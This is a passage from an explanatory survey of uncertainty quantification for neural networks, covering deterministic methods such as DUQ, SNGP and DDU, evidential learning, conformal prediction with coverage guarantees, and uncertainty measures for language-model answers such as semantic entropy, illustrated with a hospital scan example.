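Here, h(x) denotes the features of input x, and L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. The lower bound prevents different scans from being mapped to the same features, and the upper bound prevents faint noise from changing the features much.

DUQ encourages this by adding a penalty during training when the gradient of the summed scores with respect to the input is too small or too large. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the penalty raised the AUROC for detecting photographs of house numbers as unfamiliar from 0.861 to 0.927, but lowered classification accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2%. An ordinary softmax network had an AUROC of 0.906, better than DUQ without the penalty.

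Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation of the penalty speculative because the penalty doesn't constrain every direction in which an input can change. The penalty is also hard to train with. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ failed to reach reasonable quality with a larger network on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and attributes this to the penalty. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) drops the penalty and builds both bounds into the network.

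### A final layer that becomes less certain with distance

Liu and colleagues' spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) relies on residual blocks, which many modern networks already use. A residual block adds a correction g(x) to its input x and outputs x + g(x). If the corrections for two inputs differ by at most a fraction α of the distance between the inputs, the block multiplies that distance by a factor between 1 − α and 1 + α. Spectral normalisation enforces this limit by scaling down any weight matrix that stretches its input too much.

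The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. Across ten blocks with α = 0.1, distances can shrink to 35% of their original size or grow 2.6 times. With α = 0.5, they can shrink to a thousandth. A very tight limit isn't practical either, because it pushes each block towards just copying its input. Liu and colleagues therefore tune the limit and aim to preserve distances only approximately.

SNGP also replaces the final layer with a Gaussian process, a method that bases its prediction on how similar an input is to each training example. As a scan's features move away from all the training features, the similarities and the logit approach zero, and the logit's variance v rises to a maximum. SNGP divides the logit by √(1 + πv/8) before computing the probability. In the toy network, a scan at x = 10 would get a probability close to 0.5 instead of almost 1. An exact Gaussian process would be too slow,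 so SNGP approximates it with 1,024 random features and a Laplace approximation, and still needs only one pass per scan.

Liu and colleagues prove that equal probabilities minimise the worst possible expected score when a model has no information about an input. But an ambiguous scan like patient A's also gets a probability of 0.5, so a doctor would need to see the variance as well to tell the two cases apart.

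On CIFAR-10, most of SNGP's benefit came from the new final layer. The AUROC for detecting house numbers was 0.964 without spectral normalisation and 0.960 with it. Spectral normalisation mattered more for a language model that had to recognise requests outside its range of services, raising the AUROC from 0.941 to 0.969.

### Measuring density after training

Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), a method from Mukhoti and colleagues, keeps spectral normalisation and residual blocks but leaves the softmax in place. After training, DDU makes one further pass through the training data to fit a Gaussian to the features of each class. The density of these Gaussians at a new scan's features measures how similar the scan is to the training data.

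DDU then uses the density and the entropy of the softmax. If the density is low, the scan is unfamiliar and nobody should rely on the softmax. If the density is high, the entropy shows whether the scan is clear or ambiguous. The knee scan should have a low density, while patient A's scan should have a high density and a high entropy.

Mukhoti and colleagues tested this separation with active learning on handwritten digits, drawn from a pool with 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. When they used DDU to choose which digits to label, the network reached 70% accuracy after 240 labels. Accuracy never rose above about 50% when they used softmax entropy, which favours ambiguous digits.

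Gillis and Trappenberg point out that density methods can't represent several competing explanations of the data, as the four models did for patient B. They also cite Postels and colleagues' warning that the methods' reliability depends on the architecture and training. Mukhoti and colleagues' results fit that warning. On ImageNet-O, a set of unfamiliar photographs chosen to be difficult, DDU scored 59.4% with a residual network, compared with 55.5% for an ensemble of three. With an older design that lacks residual blocks, DDU scored 51.7%, barely above guessing, and the ensemble scored 56.6%.

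### Learned evidence

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir proposed evidential deep learning in 2018. Their network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence for each answer. Adding 1 to each amount gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible sets of probabilities. A single network can therefore provide both probabilities and a measure of how certain they are.

Suppose the evidence for cancer, a benign growth and healthy tissue is (8, 1, 0). Adding 1 to each value gives the parameters (9, 2, 1), which sum to 12. Dividing each parameter by 12 gives mean probabilities of 0.75, 0.17 and 0.08. The leftover uncertainty is the number of classes divided by the sum, 3/12 = 0.25. Parameters of (90, 20, 10) would give the same probabilities but a leftover uncertainty of only 0.025. With no evidence, the parameters are (1, 1, 1), the probabilities are equal and the leftover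 uncertainty is 1.

The difficulty is how to teach a network the right amount of evidence. Sensoy and colleagues' main loss is the expected squared error under the Dirichlet distribution:

Σₖ (yₖ − p̄ₖ)² + Σₖ p̄ₖ(1 − p̄ₖ) / (S + 1)

Here, yₖ is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others, p̄ₖ is the mean probability, and S is the sum of the parameters. If the patient has cancer, the parameters (9, 2, 1) give a loss of 0.097 + 0.031, and (90, 20, 10) give 0.097 + 0.003. The second term falls as S grows, whichever diagnosis is correct. The network can therefore always reduce this loss by scaling up its parameters, which represents more evidence, even if its training data contained only a few similar scans.

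Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman made the general form of this argument in 2022. A label records one outcome, such as cancer, but not how certain a learner should be about the probability of cancer. Minimising a loss on labels therefore doesn't train the network to report its uncertainty about that probability accurately.

Sensoy and colleagues add a penalty on evidence for wrong answers, which stops the total evidence from growing without limit when similar scans have different diagnoses. But the final total then depends on the weight of the penalty, so a developer who doubles that weight changes the reported uncertainty even though the scans are the same.

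Shen, Ryu and colleagues took up the criticism in 2024 in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* They analysed a broad family of these losses and found that the reported epistemic uncertainty doesn't vanish even with unlimited data. They argue that evidential networks can do well on practical tasks despite poor uncertainty estimates. In their view, the networks work more like detectors of unfamiliar inputs, using the overall level of the outputs, which the softmax discards.

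One can defend evidential methods on those grounds, since an alarm for knee scans doesn't have to be a correct posterior. Liu and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.984 on house numbers with the evidential formula for leftover uncertainty, compared with 0.960 for SNGP's top probability in their main results. This supports using the formula as a detection score, but it doesn't support evidential training.

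Posterior networks, which Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann introduced in 2020, instead calculate the evidence from the density of the training features, so that it decreases far from the data. This addresses the concern about unfamiliar scans better than it addresses the criticism by Bengs and colleagues, because the network still learns its features and densities by minimising a loss on labels.

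Recent tests haven't favoured either version. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) compared many methods on ImageNet using the same base network. Sensoy and colleagues' method and posterior networks were both consistently worse than an ordinary network for deciding which predictions to withhold, and both were among the worst at detecting images very different from the training images. Hüllermeier co-authored both this benchmark and the 2022 critique, so a replication by a defender of these methods would carry extra weight. For now, a hospital has little reason to read an evidential output as a measure of how much the network has learned about a given case.

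### Sensitivity to small changes

Suppose test-time augmentation makes three slightly rotated copies of a scan. If the predicted probability of cancer is 0.88 for the original and 0.86, 0.90 and 0.89 for the copies, the prediction is stable, but if the copies give 0.35, 0.95 and 0.60, it depends on how the patient lay in the scanner. Ayhan and Berens, who applied the method to medical images in 2018, interpret the spread in these predictions as aleatoric uncertainty.

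The alterations mustn't change the true diagnosis. Rotating the image of a growth is harmless, but stretching it can distort the outline that a radiologist would judge. Predictions can also be stable on unfamiliar inputs. In the toy network, values of x between 9 and 11 all give a probability of almost 1, so small changes around x = 10 don't show that the input is unfamiliar. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* reports an AUROC of 81.6% for augmentation on house numbers, compared with 82.9% for an ensemble and 89.6% for DDU. Augmentation needs less training and storage than an ensemble, but each altered copy needs its own pass through the network.

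A newer method considers small changes to the weights instead of the scan. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, start from the variance of a predicted probability across plausible weights. If the probability changes roughly in a straight line near the trained weights, then

variance ≈ gᵀΣg

where g is the gradient, which lists how much the probability changes with each weight, and Σ describes how uncertain the weights are and how they vary together. Assuming that all weights are equally and independently uncertain reduces this to the squared length of the gradient, apart from a constant. The aleatoric estimate is p(1 − p). Both come from one pass forward through the network and one pass back.

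The developers of large language models seldom release their training data, so anyone else must either use the seemingly crude assumption about Σ or estimate Σ from other text. Grünefeld and colleagues compared these approaches on a classifier of newsgroup posts. With the simple assumption, the ranking of posts had a correlation of 0.979 with the ranking based on the full training data. When Σ was estimated from posts on a single group of topics, the correlation was 0.920 to 0.962.

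The straight-line approximation can fail far from the data. In the toy network with a slope of 2, suppose the slope has a standard deviation of 1. The estimated variance of the probability then equals the squared gradient, which is 0.011 at x = 1 and practically zero at x = 10. The actual variance is about 0.016 at x = 1 and 0.018 at x = 10. A slope below zero would reverse the answer at x = 10, but the gradient at a slope of 2 doesn't reflect this. Grünefeld and colleagues argue that detecting unfamiliar inputs is the wrong test of Bayesian uncertainty, which depends on the plausible weights and not on distance alone. That objection doesn't apply here, because the estimate misses the Bayesian uncertainty itself.

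The method was checked against Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on small problems. For classification, rank correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.99. Agreement was worst for networks of intermediate size and rose again to 0.87 at about a million weights. On a curved regression problem, the correlation was 0.81, compared with 0.97 for a Laplace approximation.

Grünefeld and colleagues then used the estimates to predict which answers from four language models were wrong. On questions about common misconceptions, the two estimates together had an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.55 for asking the model to judge its own answer. On trivia, self-judgement did better, with 0.69 compared with 0.61 for the estimates. The epistemic estimate alone was close to guessing on trivia, at 0.52, probably because a model can have low epistemic uncertainty about a wrong answer.

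The method was 46 to 107 times faster than competing methods, not counting the time to generate the answer. But gradient sizes can't be compared directly across models. A classifier trained on three models to predict errors did no better than chance on the fourth. Grünefeld and colleagues themselves say that results vary too much to be used for judging individual answers.

### Cost and detection compared with ensembles

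The table combines van Amersfoort and colleagues' timings for DUQ with AUROCs from Mukhoti and colleagues, who trained every network on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 is the harder test because its photographs have the same style as CIFAR-10's but show different objects.

| Method | Training | Predicting one image | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network (softmax entropy) | One run | One pass | 94.4% | 89.4% |
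| DUQ | One run, about five times as slow | One pass, about 25% slower | 93.7% | 85.9% |
| SNGP | One run with a modified network | One pass, plus extra work in the last layer | 94.0% | 91.1% |
| DDU | One run, then one pass through the data | One pass, plus the density | 97.9% | 91.3% |
| Ensemble of five | Five runs | Five passes | 97.7% | 92.1% |

DUQ's gradient penalty makes each pass through the training data about as slow as training an ensemble of five ordinary networks. Once trained, DUQ makes predictions about four times as fast as the ensemble.

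The ranking of the methods isn't settled. Using the same network design and the same two sets of images, Liu and colleagues found that SNGP did better than an ensemble of ten on house numbers (0.960 against 0.947), but Mukhoti and colleagues found that it did worse than an ensemble of five. The two groups used different uncertainty scores, and each found that its own method did well.

Results are also mixed in Hofman and colleagues' newer benchmark. Ensembles clearly beat an ordinary network on ImageNet at detecting images very different from the training data, but the ordinary network was highly competitive at deciding which predictions to withhold. In active learning on CIFAR-10, DUQ came close to the ensembles. The ensembles' advantage there came mainly from higher accuracy, since they did well even when the images to label were chosen at random.

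Developers can also combine ensembles with SNGP. An ensemble draws on different features, while SNGP changes how one set of features affects confidence. Liu and colleagues' ensemble of ten SNGP networks had an ECE of 0.042 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, compared with 0.092 for an ordinary ensemble and 0.099 for a single SNGP network. The combination again requires training and running ten networks, but a hospital with the resources for an ensemble can build it from SNGP networks instead of ordinary ones.

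## Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction adds a guarantee that the estimates described so far lack. It uses labelled scans to turn any of them, from a softmax probability to an ensemble's disagreement, into a set of possible answers. The developer chooses the coverage, the share of cases in which the set contains the true answer.

A 90% prediction set comes from a procedure that includes the true diagnosis for at least 90% of patients on average. This differs from a network giving cancer a probability of 0.90, which applies to one patient and may be badly calibrated. Suppose the procedure returns one diagnosis for 60 of 100 patients and is right for 58 of them. For the other 40, it returns two or three diagnoses, and the true one is among them for 32. Coverage is 90% overall, but 97% for the single-diagnosis sets and 80% for the larger ones.

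### Split conformal prediction

Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and others developed conformal prediction. Its most common version, split conformal prediction, dates from 2002 and works with any trained network:

1. Set aside n labelled scans that the network did not train on, called the calibration set.
2. Give each scan a score for how badly the prediction fits the true diagnosis. The simplest score is one minus the probability that the network gave to that diagnosis.
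3. Sort the scores and take the kth smallest as the cut-off, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and α is the error allowance.
4. For a new scan, work out the score that each possible diagnosis would get if it were true. Return every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

With 99 calibration scans and an error allowance of 10%, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.85. A new scan has probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05 for four diagnoses, which give scores of 0.40, 0.75, 0.90 and 0.95. The set contains the first two diagnoses because their scores are below the cut-off. Their probabilities add up to only 0.85, which is consistent with 90% coverage because the coverage comes from the calibration scans, not the softmax.

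A set can also be empty. If the cut-off were 0.35, a diagnosis would need a probability of at least 0.65, and none of the four reaches that. An empty set always counts as a miss, so a hospital would do best to call a radiologist when one occurs.

### Why the coverage holds

The new patient's score for her true diagnosis is unknown, but if she comes from the same population as the 99 calibration patients, this score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when added to theirs. Her set contains the true diagnosis exactly when this score is no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score. Without ties, this happens when its rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90/100. Ties can only raise the coverage.

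With other numbers of calibration scans, rounding k up adds a little. Without ties, the general result is

1 − α ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

so for 99 scans the coverage is at least 90% and at most 91%.

The argument assumes only that every rank is equally likely. This is true if the calibration patients and the new patient are exchangeable, which *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) defines as having a joint distribution that stays the same when their order changes. Patients drawn independently from one population are exchangeable. The network doesn't have to be accurate or calibrated. But developers can't reuse the training scans for calibration, because a network usually fits those better than new ones, and the cut-off would be too low.

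A poor network needs larger prediction sets to achieve the same coverage. In *MRC-Net*, a plant disease classifier correctly identified the disease in only 38.9% of the photographs in one dataset. Its prediction sets still had 90.8% coverage, but they contained 2.68 diseases on average. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, point out that the guarantee would hold even if the scores were random noise, though the sets would then be random selections of labels.

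The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. Once a hospital has fixed its 99 scans, its long-run coverage will be above or below 90%, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points across such sets. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration examples, which typically keep coverage between 88% and 92%. Small shortfalls in a test are therefore hard to interpret. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* reports coverage of 94.2%, 89.7% and 79.7% against targets of 95%, 90% and 80%. It sensibly concludes that such results don't prove the method invalid but rule out claiming that the test met its targets.

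The choice of score affects who gets the larger sets. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, using one minus the probability of the true class as the score gives the smallest sets on average, but tends to cover hard groups too rarely and easy ones too often. Adaptive prediction sets reduce this problem by using a different score, the sum of the probabilities from the most likely diagnosis down to the true one. If the true diagnosis in the example were the third most likely, the score would be 0.60 + 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.95.

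A prediction set can contain the true answer and still not make sense to an expert. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared prediction sets for images of cervical cells with the labels that several experts had given each image. The three conformal methods it tested reliably covered the true class but often added classes that the experts thought unlikely.

### Intervals for quantities

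For a tumour's diameter, the simplest score is the absolute error of the network's estimate. If the cut-off is 5 mm, every patient's interval extends 5 mm on either side of the estimate, whether the tumour's outline is sharp or fuzzy.

*Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) lets the interval's width vary. The method trains a network to output two quantiles, such as a diameter that 5% of similar tumours fall below and one that 95% fall below. For the upper quantile, the training penalty for each millimetre the output is too low is 19 times the penalty for each millimetre it is too high, so the network learns to output a diameter that about one similar tumour in 20 exceeds.

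These quantiles can be wrong for new patients, and Romano and colleagues found that the intervals from neural networks could cover far too few cases. The conformal step corrects them with the score

s = max(lower − y, y − upper)

where y is the true diameter. If the network's interval is 9 to 19 mm and the tumour measures 21 mm, the score is 2. If the tumour measures 14 mm, the score is −5, because the true value lies 5 mm inside the nearest limit. The cut-off is again the kth smallest calibration score. A cut-off of 1.5 widens the new patient's interval to between 7.5 and 20.5 mm, and a negative cut-off would narrow it. The ranking argument applies unchanged, so the coverage has the same lower and upper limits.

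In a simulation with uneven noise and a 90% coverage target, ordinary split conformal intervals were all 2.91 long, while the quantile version's averaged 1.99 with nearly the same coverage. A network that outputs a mean and standard deviation, like Kendall and Gal's, can also supply the starting interval. Developers then calibrate how many standard deviations to allow on each side. Angelopoulos and Bates prefer quantiles where possible, because a standard deviation may not match the right quantile when the errors don't follow a bell curve.

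### An average over patients

Suppose 80% of a hospital's patients are scanned on a new machine and 20% on an old one. If the prediction sets contain the correct diagnosis for 95% of the first group and 70% of the second, overall coverage is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 90%. This meets a 90% guarantee, but 30% of patients scanned on the old machine get a set without their diagnosis. Statisticians call coverage averaged over everyone marginal coverage. Conditional coverage would require at least 90% coverage for every possible input.

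Prediction sets can also reach 90% average coverage while missing every cancer. The base-rate model gives every patient a 0.10 probability of cancer, so the score is 0.10 for healthy patients and 0.90 for sick ones. If 90 of the 99 calibration patients are healthy, the 90th smallest score is 0.10, and the set for every new patient contains only "no cancer". These sets cover the 90% of patients who are healthy and none of those who have cancer.

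Tests on real data have found milder gaps in coverage between groups. *Robust Prediction-Reliability Assessment in Biomedical Sensing and Classification Under Data Scarcity* applied standard split conformal prediction to 4,900 chest X-rays with an error allowance of 10%. Overall coverage was exactly 90.0% (490 errors), but it was 84.2% in one class and 92.0% in the other. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) likewise found that the standard method met its overall target on hospital records from the MIMIC-IV database, but coverage was lower for several clinically important groups.

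### Why no method can promise 90% to each patient

In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) credit Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) with proving that exact conditional coverage is impossible without assumptions about the data. Any method that guarantees such coverage for every possible distribution produces intervals with infinite expected length at almost every input, except inputs that have a positive probability of recurring exactly.

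This is because an exact combination of continuous measurements practically never repeats, so the data contain no patient identical to the new one. Unless we assume that similar patients have similar tumours, we can't use other patients' data to rule out any diameter for hers, and only an interval that includes every diameter would be safe.

A weaker guarantee is nearly as impractical. Barber and colleagues consider 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, however one defines the group. Raising overall coverage to 99.5% achieves this. At most 0.5% of all patients then get an interval that misses the true value, and even if they all belong to one group containing a tenth of the population, they make up only 5% of that group. The intervals would be extremely wide, but Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do much better.

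Both results concern guarantees that hold for every distribution. Under smoothness assumptions, conditional coverage is achievable in the limit of unlimited data, and a good score can come close to it in practice. Researchers have also pursued relaxed versions of conditional coverage, as *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) describes. For a hospital, the most practical version is coverage within groups named in advance.

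### Calibrating by group or by diagnosis

Group-wise calibration runs the procedure separately for each group, so the old and new scanners get their own cut-offs. The ranking argument then applies within each group, so each has 90% coverage. The developers can also calibrate separately for each diagnosis. For a new scan, they compare the score for cancer with the cut-off from past cancer patients, and the score for no cancer with the cut-off from past patients without cancer. The base-rate model would then return both answers for every patient, because it cannot distinguish those with cancer from those without.

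*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), an audit of predictions about Alzheimer's disease, reports that each group needs at least 19 calibration cases for a finite interval at an error allowance of 5%. With exactly 19, the cut-off is the largest score in the group, so a single unusual scan can determine it. Combining two scanners, two sexes and five age bands makes 20 groups, which need at least 380 cases in total and far more for a stable result.

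Finer methods don't split the data into separate groups. Some fit the coverage across many overlapping groups at once, and others, called localised methods, give more weight to calibration patients who resemble the new one. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* reports that methods aimed at finer groups often return larger sets, and that the results of localised methods vary more between random splits of the data. The paper proposes a competing method, which may bias the comparison, but larger sets are to be expected when a procedure has to maintain coverage for more groups with the same data.

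### When the patients or the machines change

Exchangeability fails when new patients differ systematically from the calibration patients. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* shows how far coverage can then fall. It applied four conformal procedures to a classifier of pancreatic cancer subtypes and tested them on a different cohort. With a target of 95%, coverage was between 78.0% and 85.3%. The procedure with the highest coverage gave exactly one subtype for every patient and was wrong for about 15% of them, three times the 5% allowed. All four procedures met a target of 80%, so testing at that level alone would not have revealed the problem.

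One of those procedures already included the standard correction, which is to weight the calibration cases. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a hospital that calibrated on equal numbers of infants and adults, although only 5% of its future scans will be of infants. Each infant's score gets a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 and each adult's a weight of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, and the cut-off becomes a quantile of the weighted scores. This restores the coverage guarantee, though with 100 calibration scans the result is about as noisy as it would be with 55 equally weighted ones.

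This correction assumes that the hospital knows the weights and that only the mix of patients has changed. If a new laboratory process changes how a measurement relates to the diagnosis, reweighting old patients will not fix the cut-off. In the pancreatic study, coverage was 84.7% with and without weighting.

For gradual change, developers can give recent cases more weight. Angelopoulos and Bates state a bound on how much coverage this can lose:

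loss ≤ 2 Σᵢ wᵢεᵢ

Here wᵢ is the normalised weight of calibration case i, and εᵢ measures how far its distribution lies from the new patient's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Old cases reduce the guaranteed coverage only slightly if their weights are small. But the developers never know the εᵢ exactly, so the bound is more useful for choosing weights than for certifying a result.

Online adjustment, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, updates the error allowance as diagnoses come in. With a step size of 0.01 and a target error rate of 10%, each set that misses the true diagnosis lowers the allowance by 0.009, which enlarges the next sets, and each set that includes it raises the allowance by 0.001. These changes balance when one set in ten misses, so coverage approaches 90% over time even if the data drift, but it can be poor for a while after a sudden change. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal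 Prediction* (2024) cites later versions that shrink the steps over time or use a feedback rule from control engineering. All of these methods need the true diagnoses, and a hospital may wait weeks for a biopsy result or never perform a biopsy on patients it sends home.

Conformal calibration can also set a threshold for flagging unfamiliar scans. If a method such as DDU gives each scan an unfamiliarity score, the threshold can be the 90th smallest score among 99 ordinary scans. On average, at most 10% of further ordinary scans will score above it. This limits false alarms but doesn't determine how many knee scans will exceed the threshold.

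### Controlling other kinds of error

A prediction set is often partly right. A network that outlines a tumour marks thousands of pixels, and missing a few at the edge matters less than missing half the tumour. Conformal risk control replaces the miss rate with any bounded loss that can't increase as the set grows, such as the fraction of tumour pixels outside the outline. The developers lower the probability threshold for including a pixel until the average loss on the calibration scans is slightly below the target. With 1,000 scans, a target of 10% and a maximum loss of 1, that average must be at most 9.91%, and the expected loss for a new patient is then at most 10%.

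This guarantee also holds only on average. A procedure has an average loss of 10% whether it outlines nine tumours perfectly and misses the tenth, or misses a tenth of every tumour. A hospital that cares about the difference has to choose a loss that reflects it, such as one that counts any outline missing more than a fifth of the tumour as a complete failure.

### Language models

A language model can produce too many possible answers to score them all. *Conformal Language Modeling* (2023) therefore samples answers one after another and calibrates a rule for when to stop, aiming for a set that contains at least one correct answer with a chosen probability. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) has the same aim. The user still has to work out which answers in the set are correct.

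The method in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) instead returns a single answer with its doubtful claims deleted. Suppose a model summarises a patient's record in four claims, with confidence scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.30, and only the third claim is false. The summary's calibration score is 0.60, the lowest cut-off that leaves only true claims above it. With 99 such summaries, the 90th smallest calibration score becomes the cut-off for new summaries, and the method deletes every claim whose confidence score doesn't exceed it. On average, at least 90% of the shortened summaries will then contain no false claim.

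Deleting claims has the same effect as enlarging a prediction set. "Born in Kentucky" is compatible with more birthplaces than "born in Hodgenville, Kentucky", so it is more likely to be true. In Mohri and Hashimoto's tests on GPT-4, deleting claims raised the share of answers without a false claim from 30% to 80% for short biographies, from 78% to 93% for questions typed into a search engine, and from 75% to 95% for mathematics problems, while keeping most of the claims.

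However, an answer with no claims left counts as correct. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the method on models that could consult a reference text containing the information they needed. At high targets, many of the filtered answers were empty or too thin to answer the question. They propose also measuring how often an answer keeps enough correct information to be useful. They also found that small models trained to check whether a text supports a claim scored claims at least as well as large language models, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

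The guarantee can fail when the calibration data differ from the test data. Calibrating the filter on GPT-4's claims and applying it to a smaller model's answers brought factuality below the target, especially in mathematics. Factuality also fell sharply when Chen and colleagues replaced some true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data restored the target but left many more answers empty. A hospital that switches to a new language model would therefore have to label new summaries before relying on the filter.

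Filtering can also break an argument. If a proof's second step is removed, the third may no longer follow, even if it is true. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the guarantee to reasoning, where claims depend on earlier ones. In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) accept or reject whole answers instead of removing claims. They multiply the confidence scores of an answer's claims, so three claims at 0.9 give 0.73, and accept only answers whose product reaches a calibrated threshold. They also let the model abstain, because some questions have no acceptable answer. In tests on biographies and mathematics, their method met the same factuality targets as filtering and gave more useful answers, particularly where the claims depended heavily on one another.

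## Uncertainty in the answers of language models

Most of the estimates so far concern a fixed list of answers or a single number. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it can word the same diagnosis in thousands of ways. Suppose the hospital adds a language model that reads scans and replies in sentences. A doctor asks it about a shadow on a scan, and it replies that the shadow is a benign growth. She wants to know how likely this is to be wrong, but she can't read that directly from the model's token probabilities.

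### What token probabilities measure

At each step, the softmax assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one of them. The probability of the whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a reply of 20 tokens has a probability of 0.12 and a reply of 40 tokens has a probability of 0.015, although the longer reply is no less likely to be true. Averaging the token probabilities removes the effect of length, but the result still depends on how the reply is worded.

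Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, use the example of a question about Scotland's capital. A model might reply "The capital of Scotland is Edinburgh" with probability 0.5 or "It is Edinburgh" with probability 0.4. The model then gives Edinburgh a probability of at least 0.9, which cannot be seen from either reply's probability alone.

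Adding up the probabilities of all the wordings of an answer would give the probability that the model produces that answer, which isn't the probability that the answer is true. Training on text rewards a model for predicting what people write, so a common misconception can have a high probability. The probability of an answer also depends on the sampling temperature, which rescales the logits before each draw. Herbold and Lemmerich point out that changing the temperature in effect gives a different language model.

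### Semantic entropy

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023 to measure how much the meaning of a model's answers varies, regardless of their wording. It works like this:

1. Put the same question to the model several times, at a temperature high enough for the answers to vary.
2. Compare the answers in pairs and test whether each entails the other, meaning that if one is true, the other must be true as well. A small model trained to recognise entailment can do this, and so can another language model.
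3. Put answers that entail each other in the same group.
4. Give each group a probability. This can be its share of the samples, or the sum of its answers' probabilities, rescaled so that the groups add up to one.
5. Calculate the entropy over the groups.

Suppose the doctor's question produces ten replies, all worded differently. Six mean that the growth is benign, three that it is cancer, and one that the tissue is healthy. The semantic entropy is

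−(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 1.30 bits

If every wording counted as a separate, equally likely answer, the entropy would be log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. It would still be 3.32 bits if all ten replies meant that the growth was benign, although the semantic entropy would then be zero.

The entailment test has to work in both directions because a detailed answer entails a vague one. "A malignant tumour in the left lung" entails "a malignant tumour", but the second doesn't entail the first. The rule therefore puts these two answers in different groups, which raises the entropy even though they don't conflict. Ten samples also give only a rough estimate of the entropy. An answer that the model produces 5% of the time has about a 60% chance of not appearing in ten samples.

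Farquhar and colleagues brought the method to a wide audience in *Nature* in 2024. They used it to detect confabulations, which they defined as wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next, and reported that it detected them better than the entropy of the wordings did. The models they tested are now several generations old, so their ranking of methods may no longer hold.

Other methods replace the all-or-nothing groups with similarity scores between 0 and 1. Deg averages the dissimilarity over all pairs of answers, and EigV gives a count of distinct meanings that can be fractional. If every similarity is 0 or 1, the ten replies above have an EigV of 3 and a Deg of 0.54, which is the chance that two replies drawn at random (with replacement) differ in meaning.

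### Self-evaluation, stated confidence and probes

Sampling ten replies takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, but some other signals of uncertainty require less computation than sampling. Kadavath and colleagues showed in 2022 that one can give a model its own answer, ask whether the answer is true, and read off the probability of the token for "true". This question has only two possible answers, so there is no need to account for different wordings of the same answer. But whatever led the network to a wrong answer can also lead it to judge that answer true. That may be why self-judgement did worse on common misconceptions than on trivia in Grünefeld and colleagues' tests.

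Verbalised confidence is a confidence level written in the model's output, such as "I'm 80% sure". Anyone can ask a chatbot for it, even if the developer doesn't release token probabilities. But the 80% is generated text like the rest of the reply, and training a model to imitate text only weakly rewards it for matching such numbers to its error rate.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts from the network's internal activations whether an answer is correct. Developers train it on questions with known answers. Once trained, it adds almost no computation, but it requires access to the activations, which users of a commercial chatbot don't have.

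*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect probes to do well. A model computes its token probabilities from its internal state, and the meaning of a reply depends on its tokens, so each stage can lose information but can't add any. In one of the paper's examples, a model's sampled answers to a mathematics question agreed on a wrong result, but its internal state lay near a direction associated with uncertainty. This is only an illustration, from a model with half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A probe also has to learn to extract the information, and the labelled examples it learns from are limited in number and may not resemble users' questions.

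### Several right answers and unclear questions

A model's answers to a question can vary because the model lacks the relevant knowledge or because the question has several right answers. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) tested how 16 methods handle this difference and unclear questions. They built 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question has a single right answer. Another has several, such as a request to name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. The third lacks the context needed to answer it, so the correct response is to ask for clarification.

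The main measure, the prediction–rejection ratio, shows how well a method selects which answers to withhold. It is 1 if the method ranks the answers perfectly and 0 if it does no better than chance. The table gives averages over GPT-4.1 and four open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters.

| Method | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, plus unclear questions | All three types |
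|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the reply | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| EigV | 0.580 | 0.420 | 0.427 | 0.392 |
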